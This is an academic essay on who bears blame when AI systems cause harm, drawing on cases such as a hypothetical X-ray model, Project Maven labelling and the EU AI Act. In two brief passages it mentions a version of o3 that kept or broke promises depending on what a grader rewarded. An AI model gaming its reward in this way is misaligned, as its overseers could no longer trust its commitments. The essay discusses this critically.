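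Porter focuses mainly on harms that no one foresaw or was negligent in failing to foresee. In one example, David manages a care home where robots help residents to stand up. The robots' developers worked with physical therapists and specialists in ageing, and the robots adapt to each resident's preferences. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Porter accepts that the control and knowledge conditions can both fail in such cases, but argues that people are still responsible.

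Porter argues that when people delegate, the results are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, because they have put someone or something in their own place and authorised it to act for them. Merely starting something doesn't make a person responsible for all that follows. The organiser of a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible when a ball knocks out a fielder. Delegation to an AI system has three levels. Developers constrain the system's behaviour and confirm that it is ready, regulators approve it, and someone hands it the task. Porter calls all these people principals and holds that each of them must answer for their part in the decision.

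A principal may have to answer for a harm without being to blame for it. On Porter's account, a principal avoids blame only if they were not negligent and considered the moral side of the risk, such as whether the people exposed to it also benefit. The purpose of delegating must also justify the risk. This last condition is very demanding. In another example, Jacinta's self-driving car takes her to the supermarket and injures a small child who runs out from behind parked cars. She may be blameless if she uses the car because it is safer or pollutes less. But if she just enjoys being driven, Porter considers her partly to blame, even if she wasn't negligent and could not have foreseen the accident.

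Drunk driving is an imperfect model for this. We trace blame back to the drinking because everyone knows what drunk driving tends to cause. If David decided carefully and could not have foreseen the accident then either, tracing only takes us back to an earlier moment when he was blamelessly ignorant. Porter answers that delegating means committing oneself to the risk of surprises, and that no one should impose such a risk on others without a good reason. This is convincing as an account of who has to answer for the accident, and David should have to tell Tom's family why he put a robot in the room.

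It is less convincing about blame. Suppose Jacinta had been driving an ordinary car carefully, purely for pleasure, and had hit the same child. Even though her purpose was trivial, we would probably see her as we see Williams's lorry driver, who did nothing wrong. Porter thinks the risk is more serious with autonomous systems, because they may behave in surprising ways that no one can correct in time, and because every system of the same type may cause the same harm. But if the self-driving car is less likely to hit a child than Jacinta is, it would be odd to blame her more for using it than for driving herself, whatever her reasons.

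### A doctor under orders and the hospital that bought the model

Now suppose the hospital had ordered its doctors to use the X-ray model and to send home anyone who scored below 5%, unless they recorded a reason for keeping the patient. The doctor did not choose the model and had no access to the vendor's test results.

Porter assumes that principals decide voluntarily, and adds that the principal may be a manager who authorises the handover as a policy rather than the person who carries it out. In that case, the doctor is at most a minor principal and the hospital's managers are major ones.

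The doctor was not at fault merely for relying on something she didn't understand. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, observes that we constantly follow guidance we can't check. Patients take their doctors' advice without medical training, and a small child avoids the hot stove because a parent said so, perhaps without understanding burns. Ferreira calls this "mere conformity" and argues that it lets people achieve more together than if each worked everything out alone. But Ferreira assumes for the sake of argument that the guidance works, and thinks we should judge an inscrutable process by its results. So the doctor's excuse depends on whether she had good reason to believe that someone had checked the results.

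The doctor's blame also depends on what she could see for herself. The order let her keep the patient if she recorded a reason. If the patient had been coughing up blood, or the shadow on the lung was plain to any doctor, the doctor would be to blame for sending the patient home because she ignored evidence in front of her, whether or not she understood the model. If there were no such signs, she is probably not to blame. An order that threatened her job for overruling the model would reduce her blame further, though it might not remove it if the danger was obvious.

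In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026), Wood and Rebera put more weight on the judgment of the people in charge. They write mainly about soldiers but think the same arguments apply in medicine. Their default is not to deploy an opaque system. They allow exceptions if the system clearly improves matters and people have at least a minimal understanding of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious these could be. By this standard, hospital managers who couldn't say what sort of tumours the model misses should not have ordered anyone to use it.

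Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a resource that runs out. A commander who faces attacks on several fronts may become too tired or overloaded to decide well, so she may do better to let an opaque system intercept missiles and save her judgment for decisions that need it more. They also think operators can get to know an opaque system, much as a handler knows a dog, and learn to notice when the system is near its limits.

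This suits the doctor less well. A handler usually finds out quickly when the dog is wrong, but a doctor may not learn for a year that she sent home a patient with cancer, and may never learn it if the patient goes to another hospital. Without that feedback, she might become more confident in the model without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Overload also makes a system harder to supervise, and Wood and Rebera say that people have most reason to use one when they are overloaded. They do say that people should set limits on its use in advance, which for a hospital would mean deciding which patients and scanners to exclude.

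The hospital has much less of an excuse than the doctor. It chose the model and had time to investigate. Before buying, it could have asked the vendor for results on each make of scanner and run the model on old X-rays from patients whose later diagnoses it knew. If it did neither, its ignorance was culpable, since either step would probably have revealed the problem. If it did both and the mark still escaped notice, perhaps because the faulty scanner arrived later, the verdict depends on whether we accept Porter's condition about purpose:

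| | Blameworthy if blame requires negligence? | Blameworthy on Porter's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that ran no checks | Yes | Yes |
| Careful hospital that wanted to find more cancers | No | No, if it also weighed the risk fairly |
| Careful hospital that only wanted to cut costs | No | Yes |
| Doctor under orders who saw no warning signs | No | Probably not, since she did not choose to delegate |

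A careful hospital would also have kept checking the model after the new scanner arrived. Kroll stresses that changes in the world can undermine assumptions that were sound when the developers made them. A hospital that was careful at first might therefore have become negligent if it tested the model only once and then used it for years.

### Human minds are opaque too

If failing to understand a model excused the people who rely on it, people who rely on colleagues should be excused too, since they don't understand their colleagues' brains. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that human decisions are much less transparent than they look. A loan officer may form an opinion in the first few seconds and favour the better-dressed applicant. When asked for their reasons, people are often mistaken about what moved them and make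 up a justification afterwards.

We usually accept explanations of people's actions in terms of what they believe and want. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, we don't ask what her neurons were doing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of explanation the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should be enough for AI. They support a right to explanations of algorithmic decisions but object to rules that require access to a system's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should have a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can't meet the standard this implies, and that imposing it on machines could keep deep learning out of the areas where it would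 help most.

The double standard may come from a mistaken belief that we understand how humans make decisions. Young (2022), in a summary for the British Psychological Society, attributes this explanation to the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for algorithms and people. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor misread the plane's angle, and the software responded by pushing the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that the designers had let the system depend on a single sensor. We can often explain what software does by how it was designed, but we can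 rarely explain a brain that way. We can also redesign software much more easily than people, and Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that we are more responsible for what it does.

The Boeing example is easier than most because engineers wrote the software's rules themselves. For the X-ray model, the nearest equivalent to "it relied on one sensor" would be a fact about its training images.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks Zerilli and colleagues' case into two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers and that, if so, we are wrong to want it to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second, and the X-ray case suggests a reason to agree. Radiologists overlook shadows, especially when they are tired, but none would call a patient healthy because of a mark in the corner of the film. Long experience has taught us what mistakes people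 tend to make, so we can guard against them without seeing into anyone's brain, but we know far less about the mistakes of a new model.

Neither side of this debate supports the argument that opacity is an excuse. If Zerilli and colleagues are right, a model's opacity is not unusual, so it can't provide a special excuse. If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, the people who design models are answerable for more than people who rely on a human colleague.

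One difference between a model and a colleague does matter for responsibility gaps, which is that a model can't be blamed. If a human radiologist had told the doctor that the lungs were clear, the doctor would have had much the same excuse, but we would then have asked whether the radiologist was to blame. With a model, we can only ask this about the people who built, sold and bought it, and they may all have taken reasonable care. If they did, no one is to blame for a mistake that might have been a person's fault had a person made it. This gap would remain even if everyone could see exactly how the model worked.

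### What the hospital still owes the patient

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, thinks the patient is entitled to know why the hospital sent her home. The usual argument for explainable AI is that people who use a system should know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh adds that responsibility is a relation between the party who acts and the party who is affected, and that the latter may demand reasons. Like Kiener's view of the lorry driver, this leaves the patient with a claim to an explanation even if the doctor is blameless. Coeckelbergh also stresses the need for records of who did what and when, because the cause may lie in an old dataset or a faulty sensor.

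Zerilli and colleagues note that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and expect to hear only the factors that mattered most. The patient wants to know why the doctor sent her home instead of ordering another scan, and she could not learn that from a printout of the model's weights. If the system showed the main factors that led to one result rather than the other, such as "no nodule wider than 8 mm", the doctor could compare them with the X-ray before deciding and repeat them to the patient afterwards.

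Such a system might still mislead both of them. Kroll warns that systems also produce explanations for their wrong answers, and that people tend to trust a machine's output. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* likewise argues in its abstract that transparency will bring only limited gains in answerability, because sophisticated algorithms are usually inherently opaque. An explanation can also be true without justifying a decision. "The scanner left a mark" explains the 4%, but doesn't justify sending anyone home. Explaining one patient's score also might not reveal that everyone scanned on the same machine faced a higher risk.

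An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, suggests that public agencies should explain a decision made with AI as they would any other, in ordinary language, and remain fully responsible for it however they reached it. A hospital that followed this rule would have to explain why it relied on the model's low number, including what tests it had run, whether they covered the make of scanner used on the patient, and who set the threshold at 5%. These are questions about people's decisions, so the hospital can answer them even if no one understands the model. If it has no answers, that is evidence that it never had good grounds for relying on the model, which may be a reason to blame it.

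## Does not knowing the purpose excuse the people who take part?

Unlike the hospital's managers, who could say what they wanted the X-ray model for, many people who help make AI systems don't know what the systems are for. They label images or transcribe recordings for an unnamed client. If someone later uses the system for something terrible, these workers can say they didn't know the purpose of their work. If that is a good excuse, a company could give it to everyone it hires by telling them nothing.

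### The man who only wanted his pay

In sections 25 and 27 of *Intention*, Anscombe discusses a bolder excuse. The man at the pump knows that the water is poisoned. When someone accuses him of murder, he answers that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job.

If we ask the man at the pump why he is poisoning the people in the house, and he answers "I didn't care about that," he gives no reason for poisoning them. By Anscombe's criteria, he therefore isn't doing it intentionally. He would pump clean water just as willingly. But his saying that he didn't care isn't enough to settle the matter. Suppose that pumping is not his usual job, and the poisoner has hired him to pump water he knows is poisoned. He may still care only about the money, but he now earns it by pumping poisoned water, so he intends to pump it.

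The man at the pump can't settle what he intends by what he tells himself either. Speaks points out that someone might say inwardly "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke, so saying the words can't be what makes an intention. In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) describes what would follow if people could assign any intention they liked to whatever they did. Chopping vegetables could count as commuting or enlisting in the army, and the man could answer a murder charge by announcing that he had decided to intend only his wages. Millgram doubts that this refutes philosophers who think intentions are states of mind, since they can insist that the state has to fit what the person is doing. But on either view, the man can't choose an intention to suit his defence.

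Even if he is sincerely indifferent to the poison, he is not excused. Anscombe calls such an effect voluntary, though not intentional, because he knew his pumping would cause it and could have prevented it by stopping. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh, 2015) explains that this distinction matters a great deal to Anscombe. She thinks it is always murder to bomb civilians as a means of winning a war, but it may not be murder to bomb an arms factory knowing that some civilians will die. But in a pamphlet she wrote as a student in 1939, which Cavanaugh quotes, she says that nothing excuses an action whose consequences include a greater evil than the good it does, even if those consequences are incidental. The pumping is not excused by this standard, because the party chiefs' families also use the house and the man's wages don't outweigh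 their deaths.

The man who never heard about the poison is in a different position. God and the Good Life reproduces Anscombe's example of someone who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that the plank belongs to Smith. He saws Smith's plank, and he does so neither intentionally nor knowingly. The three pumpers compare as follows:

| The man at the pump | Does he know about the poison? | Does he intend to pump poisoned water? | Is he to blame for the families' deaths? |
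|---|---|---|---|
| Doing his usual job, uninformed | No | No | Only if he should have known |
| Doing his usual job, indifferent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hired to pump the poisoned water | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An argument from hidden purposes

The uninformed pumper's excuse suggests an argument like the one about technical opacity:

1. People who cannot see what end a process serves neither intend that end nor know that they are helping to achieve it.
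2. People are to blame for helping with a wrong only if they intended it or knew that they were helping.
3. In some AI projects, no one who takes part can see the end.
4. So no one is to blame for the wrongs that come of these projects.

The first premise is close to true by definition, but it concerns the purpose, while the second concerns the wrong, and a person can know about the wrong without knowing the purpose. A worker might know that her labels will help to bomb a village without knowing which government wants it bombed, or why. She still knows enough to refuse. Not knowing the purpose excuses people only to the extent that it keeps them from knowing about the harm.

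The second premise leaves out culpable ignorance. Speaks imagines a professor who tells a student that a comment is the stupidest he has ever heard, without realising that this is rude. We may still want to hold him responsible because he should have known, though his fault is different from that of a professor who means to be rude. Whether ignorance excuses a worker likewise depends on what she could have found out.

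The third premise fails in the cases that worry people most, because a hidden purpose normally has someone hiding it.

### Acting through someone who does not know

Criminal lawyers call the uninformed pumper an innocent agent, meaning a person through whom someone else commits a crime. According to the legal textbook chapter *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, the main perpetrator of an offence is either the person who physically commits it or someone who, with the required state of mind, uses an "innocent human agent" to commit it.

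In an English case from 1840, *Regina v. Michael*, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's small son found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the boy had followed her plan. A New York court cited the case in *People v. Adams* (1846) and wrote that when someone induces a child or a madman to commit a serious crime, "the instigator alone is guilty".

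The agent can also be a competent adult doing a job properly. In the Virginia case *Bailey v. Commonwealth*, Bailey had quarrelled by radio with a man called Murdock. He urged Murdock to wait on his porch with a gun, then phoned the police to report an armed man on a porch. Murdock fired at the officers who came, and they shot him dead. Bailey argued that he had been at home two miles away and had controlled nobody at the scene. The court applied the rule that anyone who commits a crime through an "innocent or unwitting agent" is a principal, here meaning a perpetrator.

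If a shopkeeper sells a knife to a customer who knowingly stabs someone with it, the customer did the stabbing, and the shopkeeper is at most an accomplice. Capps, in a dissertation on complicity, gives Sanford Kadish's influential explanation that another person's voluntary act generally breaks the causal chain between what someone did and the resulting crime. The officers in Murdock's garden chose to shoot, but they did not choose to take part in Bailey's scheme, so their choice doesn't break the chain back to him. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, notes that the doctrine does not generally make the instigator an accessory, because an innocent agent commits no crime to be an accessory to. By that reasoning, Bailey has to be the perpetrator.

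*Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, a reply to Williams, objects that a draft criminal code for England and Wales stated the doctrine in a way that stretches words far beyond their natural sense. It is odd to say that the mother "administered" laudanum that a little boy found on a mantelpiece. But the dispute is about which offence to charge her with, and nobody in it thinks she was innocent.

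Concealing the purpose from a worker removes her responsibility but not that of the person who deceived her. Her share doesn't pass to the deceiver, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity divided between them. If the poisoner tells the man at the pump everything and he pumps anyway, the man is to blame and the poisoner is no less to blame for the poisoning. If the poisoner deceives him instead, the man is not to blame, but the poisoner commits a second wrong by using him to kill people without giving him a chance to refuse.

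The executive at the top of an AI project might offer the opposite excuse, that they only approved a contract. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, describes a precedent from 1956, when Oxford University proposed to give Harry Truman an honorary degree and Anscombe objected that he had committed mass murder by ordering the atomic bombings. A college official replied that signing the order did not make Truman responsible. If we accepted both this excuse and the worker's, nobody would have done anything except label pictures and sign papers. But Truman signed in order to have the bombs dropped, knowing what they would do, so he carried out the bombing through other people.

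### Labelling images for Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon hired Google to work on Project Maven, which used AI to help Air Force analysts sort drone video and choose targets. The software first had to be trained to recognise objects from above. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower (later renamed Figure Eight), which split such work into tiny tasks for people around the world. Sites like this pay as little as $1 an hour.

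Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. He said clients could identify themselves but mostly stayed anonymous. A former worker said people usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data.

We can lay out what a Maven worker was doing in Anscombe's manner:

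1. She is drawing boxes around buildings and trees.
2. She is teaching software to tell buildings from trees.
3. She is helping analysts to click on a building and see the people and vehicles connected with it.
4. She is helping the Air Force to choose targets.

A worker given the usual kind of reason could follow the purpose of her work only as far as the second step. Because the reason was true, nothing she later noticed in the images would contradict it, so it concealed the steps after that better than a lie would have.

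The Intercept does not report that any strike went wrong because of these labels. Suppose that one did, and that the Air Force hit a family's house after the software misread an image. The worker did not know that the boxes she drew had anything to do with air strikes, and her ignorance was not culpable, because she probably could not have found out. Pictures taken from above might have made her wonder, but map-makers and city planners use them too, and Figure Eight also labelled images for driverless cars. She could have asked who the client was, but the platform kept most clients anonymous, so she would probably have learned nothing.

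The worker's contribution was nonetheless fairly close to the fighting. In the pamphlet on Truman that God and the Good Life reprints, Anscombe says that a farmer whose wheat the troops may eat is not supplying them with "the means of fighting". She was asking whom an army may attack, not whom we may blame, but the comparison is useful. The worker's labels were part of the targeting software, so they were closer to a weapon than the farmer's wheat is. But the worker knew less than the farmer, who knows that there is a war on and that soldiers eat bread. People can contribute a lot while knowing very little, and the worker's excuse rests only on how little she knew.

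Google's employees learned about the project and could act on it. Several resigned, others protested, and the company announced that it would not renew the work after the first phase. Even they didn't have all the facts. Executives told them the contract was worth only $9 million, while internal documents projected that it would grow to $250 million. The crowd workers never got the choice that Google's staff had. Some of them might have been happy to help the US military, and people still argue about whether Maven was wrong at all. But a worker who would have refused has a complaint against whoever kept her from knowing, even if no strike ever hit the wrong target.

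The Maven case therefore doesn't contain the kind of gap the argument predicts. Pentagon officials knew what the labels were for, and people at Google knew they were working for the Pentagon. The case differs from the poisoning mainly in that there may have been no plot. Figure Eight offered anonymity as a routine service, so the people who kept the purpose from the workers may have done so without much thought.

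### Knowing part of it

The hardest cases fall between knowing and not knowing. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes two of them at Appen, an Australian company that sells language data. Reporters found that between 2005 and 2020, American military agencies awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million, and that two of these contracts mention the Somali language.

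Ismail (not his real name) left Somalia as a child. Between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed Somali recordings for Appen, at first from a refugee camp in Kenya. One two-minute clip might have someone talking in a market, and the next might be about security in the city. Even the project manager's name was hidden. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for, but they never worked it out. "Will", who managed teams of Somali workers, knew that some of his projects were for military agencies and thought of them as mostly peaceful. But one project made him feel as if he were part of a war, and he couldn't get further answers when he asked about it.

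Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong, even if their own part made no difference and they don't care about the result. Millgram quotes an example from Anscombe in which someone signs a petition, and so joins a campaign to have prisoners tortured, to avoid trouble with the conspirators who made them promise. The signer may not want anyone tortured but is knowingly doing their part. Ismail was not, because he had no idea that there was any joint project beyond transcription. Will knowingly did his part in some military projects, though he didn't know that they involved anything wrong.

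In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin base complicity on contribution rather than on taking part in a shared project. In their view, people can be complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrongdoing and knew or should have known that they were doing so. How much blame they deserve depends partly on how bad the wrong is, how important their contribution was, how much they knew and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. This account suits partial knowledge better than a test of whether someone participated. Under it, the indifferent pumper deserves some blame for what he knew, and a pumper who wanted the chiefs' families dead deserves more.

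Will was right to start by asking what the work was for, and that counts in his favour. But a refusal to answer is a small piece of evidence. If the owner of the pump won't say what is in the water, the man has a reason to stop pumping that he didn't have before. How strong a reason depends on how bad the likely purposes are and what he would lose by stopping, and a salaried manager can usually afford to stop sooner than a refugee can. Still, the reporters couldn't establish what the military did with Appen's data, or whether Ismail's recordings had any connection with it. One of their requests for official records produced 720 fully redacted pages. Since they couldn't find the answer in the contracts, it would be harsh to say that Ismail should have worked it out from his two-minute clips.

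Legal systems also vary in what they require an accomplice to know or want, and *Complicity* (2013), a comparative legal essay with the same title as Kutz's book, examines these differences. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* explains that, despite its name, the Australian version of the doctrine doesn't require proof that the agent was innocent, so a court could convict the poisoner without first settling how much the man at the pump suspected.

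Blameless people may still feel that they have something to answer for. Joan Kinyua, who leads an association of data workers in Kenya, told the reporters that workers who learn what a project was really for go on blaming themselves. Their position resembles that of Williams's lorry driver. On Kiener's view, such a worker might owe the victims an account, but she could tell them little beyond the instructions she received. The company also owes her an account, since it used her work for something she might have refused to do.

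### When no one has decided what the model is for

In all these cases someone had the purpose in mind, but with a general-purpose model there may be no such person. A worker who rates a chatbot's answers about chemistry, for example, can't know whether she is helping students or a poisoner, and neither can the developer who pays her. No one is hiding the purpose from her, because the future users haven't decided yet what they will use the chatbot for.

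Often a user supplies the purpose later. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to poison a water tank is in the same position as Anscombe's poisoner, and is to blame in the ordinary way. But the developer is not quite an innocent agent like the nurse, who had no reason to suspect the laudanum. A developer with millions of users knows that a few of them will want to hurt people, even if it can't tell which, so it can be at fault for leaving out safeguards against a purpose it never shared.

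In other cases no one chooses the system's purpose. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted the version of o3 that kept or broke its promises depending on what the grader rewarded. If a model like that did serious damage, the argument from hidden purposes would not apply, because no one could be blamed for hiding a purpose that nobody had. We would have to ask whether people took reasonable precautions against a kind of harm they could foresee, as we did for the X-ray model.

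European lawmakers faced a version of this problem when they wrote the EU's AI Act, which sorts many systems by their "intended purpose". This is the use the provider (roughly, the developer) intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system for screening job applicants, for example, normally counts as high-risk, unlike one for suggesting recipes. The European Commission's first draft, which *De lege 2021* (2021) quotes, defined an AI system as software that works towards "human-defined objectives". The final text refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", without specifying that humans define them.

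The Act classifies a model with no single intended use by what it can do. If it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, it is a general-purpose model, and its provider must document it and inform the companies that build on it. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. If a company gives a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, to a general-purpose system that was not already high-risk, that company takes on the legal duties of a provider.

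This is a sensible way to assign duties, but it relies on what providers say about their own systems. Anscombe asked whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are, and the Act lets a provider do something close to this. A provider that writes "not for use in hiring" in its instructions may keep its system out of the high-risk class. The definition of intended purpose prevents the crudest evasions by covering advertisements as well as instructions. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but this duty doesn't apply if the provider's own description has kept the system out of that class. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its definition of intended purpose would not have helped the workers on a project like Maven.

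A legal duty does not show who is to blame. Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that accountability requires examining the obligations of both developers and deployers, including the Act's rules on human oversight. Those rules require deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. Without the authority requirement, a company could appoint someone who has no power to stop the system. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how AI leaves people unaccountable, calls this "nominal responsibility".

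### Elden on reasons that are out of reach

Elden argues that responsibility fails when the operative reasons, those that actually led to what happened, are inaccessible. Without them, on this view, we cannot properly impute the act to someone, that is, treat it as theirs to answer for. This is appealing because we usually want to know why people acted before we blame them, but it matters who lacks access to the reasons.

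The people judging a system may be unable to learn the reasons for its design. American regulators didn't learn Volkswagen's reasons for its emissions software until 2015. Accusing anyone of cheating before then would have been premature, but the managers who had approved the software were already to blame.

Elden's argument is stronger when the person who acted had no access to the reasons. If we accused a Maven worker of helping to choose targets, we would be treating the Pentagon's reasons as hers. But officials at the Pentagon had access to those reasons and can answer for them.

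In the remaining case, no person ever had the relevant reasons, as with the late version of o3. It would be a mistake to accuse its developers of wanting a model that keeps promises only to please a grader. But they had reasons for their own actions, such as leaving safety training out of that run, and they would have needed reasons to release the model. We can judge those reasons, as we can judge a drunk driver's decision to drive.

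People can also blame the wrong person when everyone's reasons are known. Suppose a company appoints an overseer who can't switch its system off, and the managers keep it running after several warnings because it saves money. Even if everyone in the company knows this, blaming the overseer for the next accident would be a mistake, because the managers decided to keep the system running.

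## Opacity that people choose: wilful ignorance and blame shifting

Managers who keep a system running after several warnings know what they are risking. Another manager might deliberately avoid receiving the warnings, so that after an accident she can truthfully say she didn't know. AI makes this easier because a model's complexity gives everyone who uses it a respectable reason for not knowing what it does.

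### Suspecting and not asking

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who correctly suspects that middle managers are doctoring the emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter again, and to avoid discussing it with engineers who might know. Unlike Volkswagen's managers, who knew about their software, he only suspects fraud and has tried to make sure he never learns more.

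On Sarch's definition, people are wilfully ignorant of an incriminating fact if they seriously suspect it, without being practically certain, and deliberately fail to take reasonable steps to find out. Someone who means to look into a suspicion but forgets is careless rather than wilfully ignorant. Some philosophers don't require a suspicion. They might count a host as wilfully ignorant if he dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy and, half-consciously, never thinks to check the salad dressing. Sarch treats this as negligence. A company that buys a hiring model it can't understand may be like the host, since it may not suspect anything in particular.

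American courts use a slightly narrower definition. In a 2011 ruling (available on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take "deliberate actions to avoid learning" of it. Sarch thinks a lower probability can be enough, so that a courier who sees a 30–40% chance of drugs in a suitcase and chooses not to look is also wilfully ignorant.

Suppose a radiographer told a hospital manager that the X-ray model seemed to miss tumours on one make of scanner, and the vendor offered the manager a free breakdown of its results by scanner. If the manager turned it down because she didn't want to reopen the contract, she would be wilfully ignorant, however little anyone understood the model's calculations. If no test could have settled the question, she would not be wilfully ignorant, because she couldn't have found out. But she would still be to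 blame if she kept using the model and the risk was too high.

### When it is as bad as knowing

Courts often punish wilfully ignorant people as if they had known, on the grounds that both are equally culpable. Sarch points out that without this rule, people would have an incentive to commit crimes without finding out the details. This is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't show that wilfully ignorant people deserve as much blame as those who know. They are at least reckless, since they act despite a suspicion, but we still need to explain what could make them as culpable as someone who knows.

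Sarch's *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) argues that wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who act knowingly only in some cases, and uses a duty of reasonable investigation to distinguish those cases. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a response to Sarch's work, summarises his conditions: the person must foresee the risk, know that they could check it without causing undue harm, and breach a duty to inform themselves. The blame for not checking then adds to the blame for taking the risk. The condition about undue harm matters in medicine, where a hospital with a faint suspicion might be right not to investigate if it could do so only by X-raying thousands of healthy people again.

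Even someone who meets all these conditions may not always be as blameworthy as someone who acts knowingly. Suppose the hospital manager has a colleague who has read the breakdown and knows that the model is sending people with cancer home. If the manager would have kept using the model whatever the breakdown showed, she was as willing as he was to harm patients, and seems just as bad. But perhaps she declined to see the breakdown because she would have felt obliged to stop using the model. Then she cares about the patients more than he does, but not enough to find out whether they are in danger. It would be reasonable to blame her slightly less, though she has little excuse.

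### Agency laundering

People can also use a process to keep others from asking about their decisions. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their example, the chair of a university department wants the department to stop teaching a subject and has the authority to decide this. To avoid a row, the chair hands the decision to a committee whose members all want to stop teaching it, and tells anyone who complains that it was the committee's decision.

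Their definition has five conditions, which they apply to the Houston school district's use of EVAAS, software that rates teachers by their students' test scores:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area. The district is responsible for hiring and firing teachers.
2. The agent gives a process, person or thing a causal role in that area. The district used EVAAS scores to decide which teachers to dismiss.
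3. The agent attributes morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability. The district said that EVAAS reliably measured students' progress.
4. This obscures the extent of the agent's own causal role. Talk of measuring progress drew attention away from the district's decision to fire people on the basis of these scores.
5. As a result, the agent fails to give an adequate account of what happened. The district told teachers that they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, which the scores were a poor way of showing.

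Even a perfect measure of students' progress would not show how much of it was due to the teacher. The American Statistical Association said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the test scores that such software uses. Technical opacity made the teachers' scores harder to challenge. Each teacher's score depends on all the others, so checking one means recalculating them all, which is very expensive.

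Rubel and colleagues argue that the main wrong in laundering is that it prevents people from demanding reasons they are entitled to, which honest delegation doesn't do. They imagine another chair who also expects the committee to drop the subject, but who appoints it because they believe departments should govern themselves. This chair only has to explain why they formed the committee, and can do so truthfully. Similarly, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores but required them to support their sentences with independent reasons, so a judge can't answer a defendant's questions by pointing to the software.

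The two chairs may do and say exactly the same things for different purposes, so the rest of the department faces teleological opacity. Their colleagues could tell them apart by seeing what each did if the committee seemed likely to keep the subject. The first chair would probably replace some members or take the decision back, and the second would accept the result. The Houston case is less clear, because officials may have sincerely believed that the scores measured good teaching. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder their agency by accident. If the officials were sincere, they still gave the teachers a bad explanation, but the comparison with money laundering doesn't fit them well.

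Rubel and colleagues also argue that people can launder agency by appealing to responsibility gaps. They return to Matthias's robot toy that injures a child, and suppose that the manufacturer never fully tested whether it could knock a toddler over. If the manufacturer then says that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen the injury, it is using the opacity to hide its failure to test. This seems right, but if the manufacturer had tested the toy thoroughly, the same explanation might be true and adequate. Rubel and colleagues don't claim that genuine gaps never occur.

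### Cheating by setting a goal

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one, and earned a cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

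In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them, and each instructed it differently. The first of these wrote rules stating what to report for each possible roll. The second chose training data from three sets of examples, in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six. The third set a goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, whichever method they were offered, and the last three rows of the table count only these people.

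| How participants reported | Number in study 1 | Number in study 2 | Honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Explicit rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Training data | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Goal setting | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

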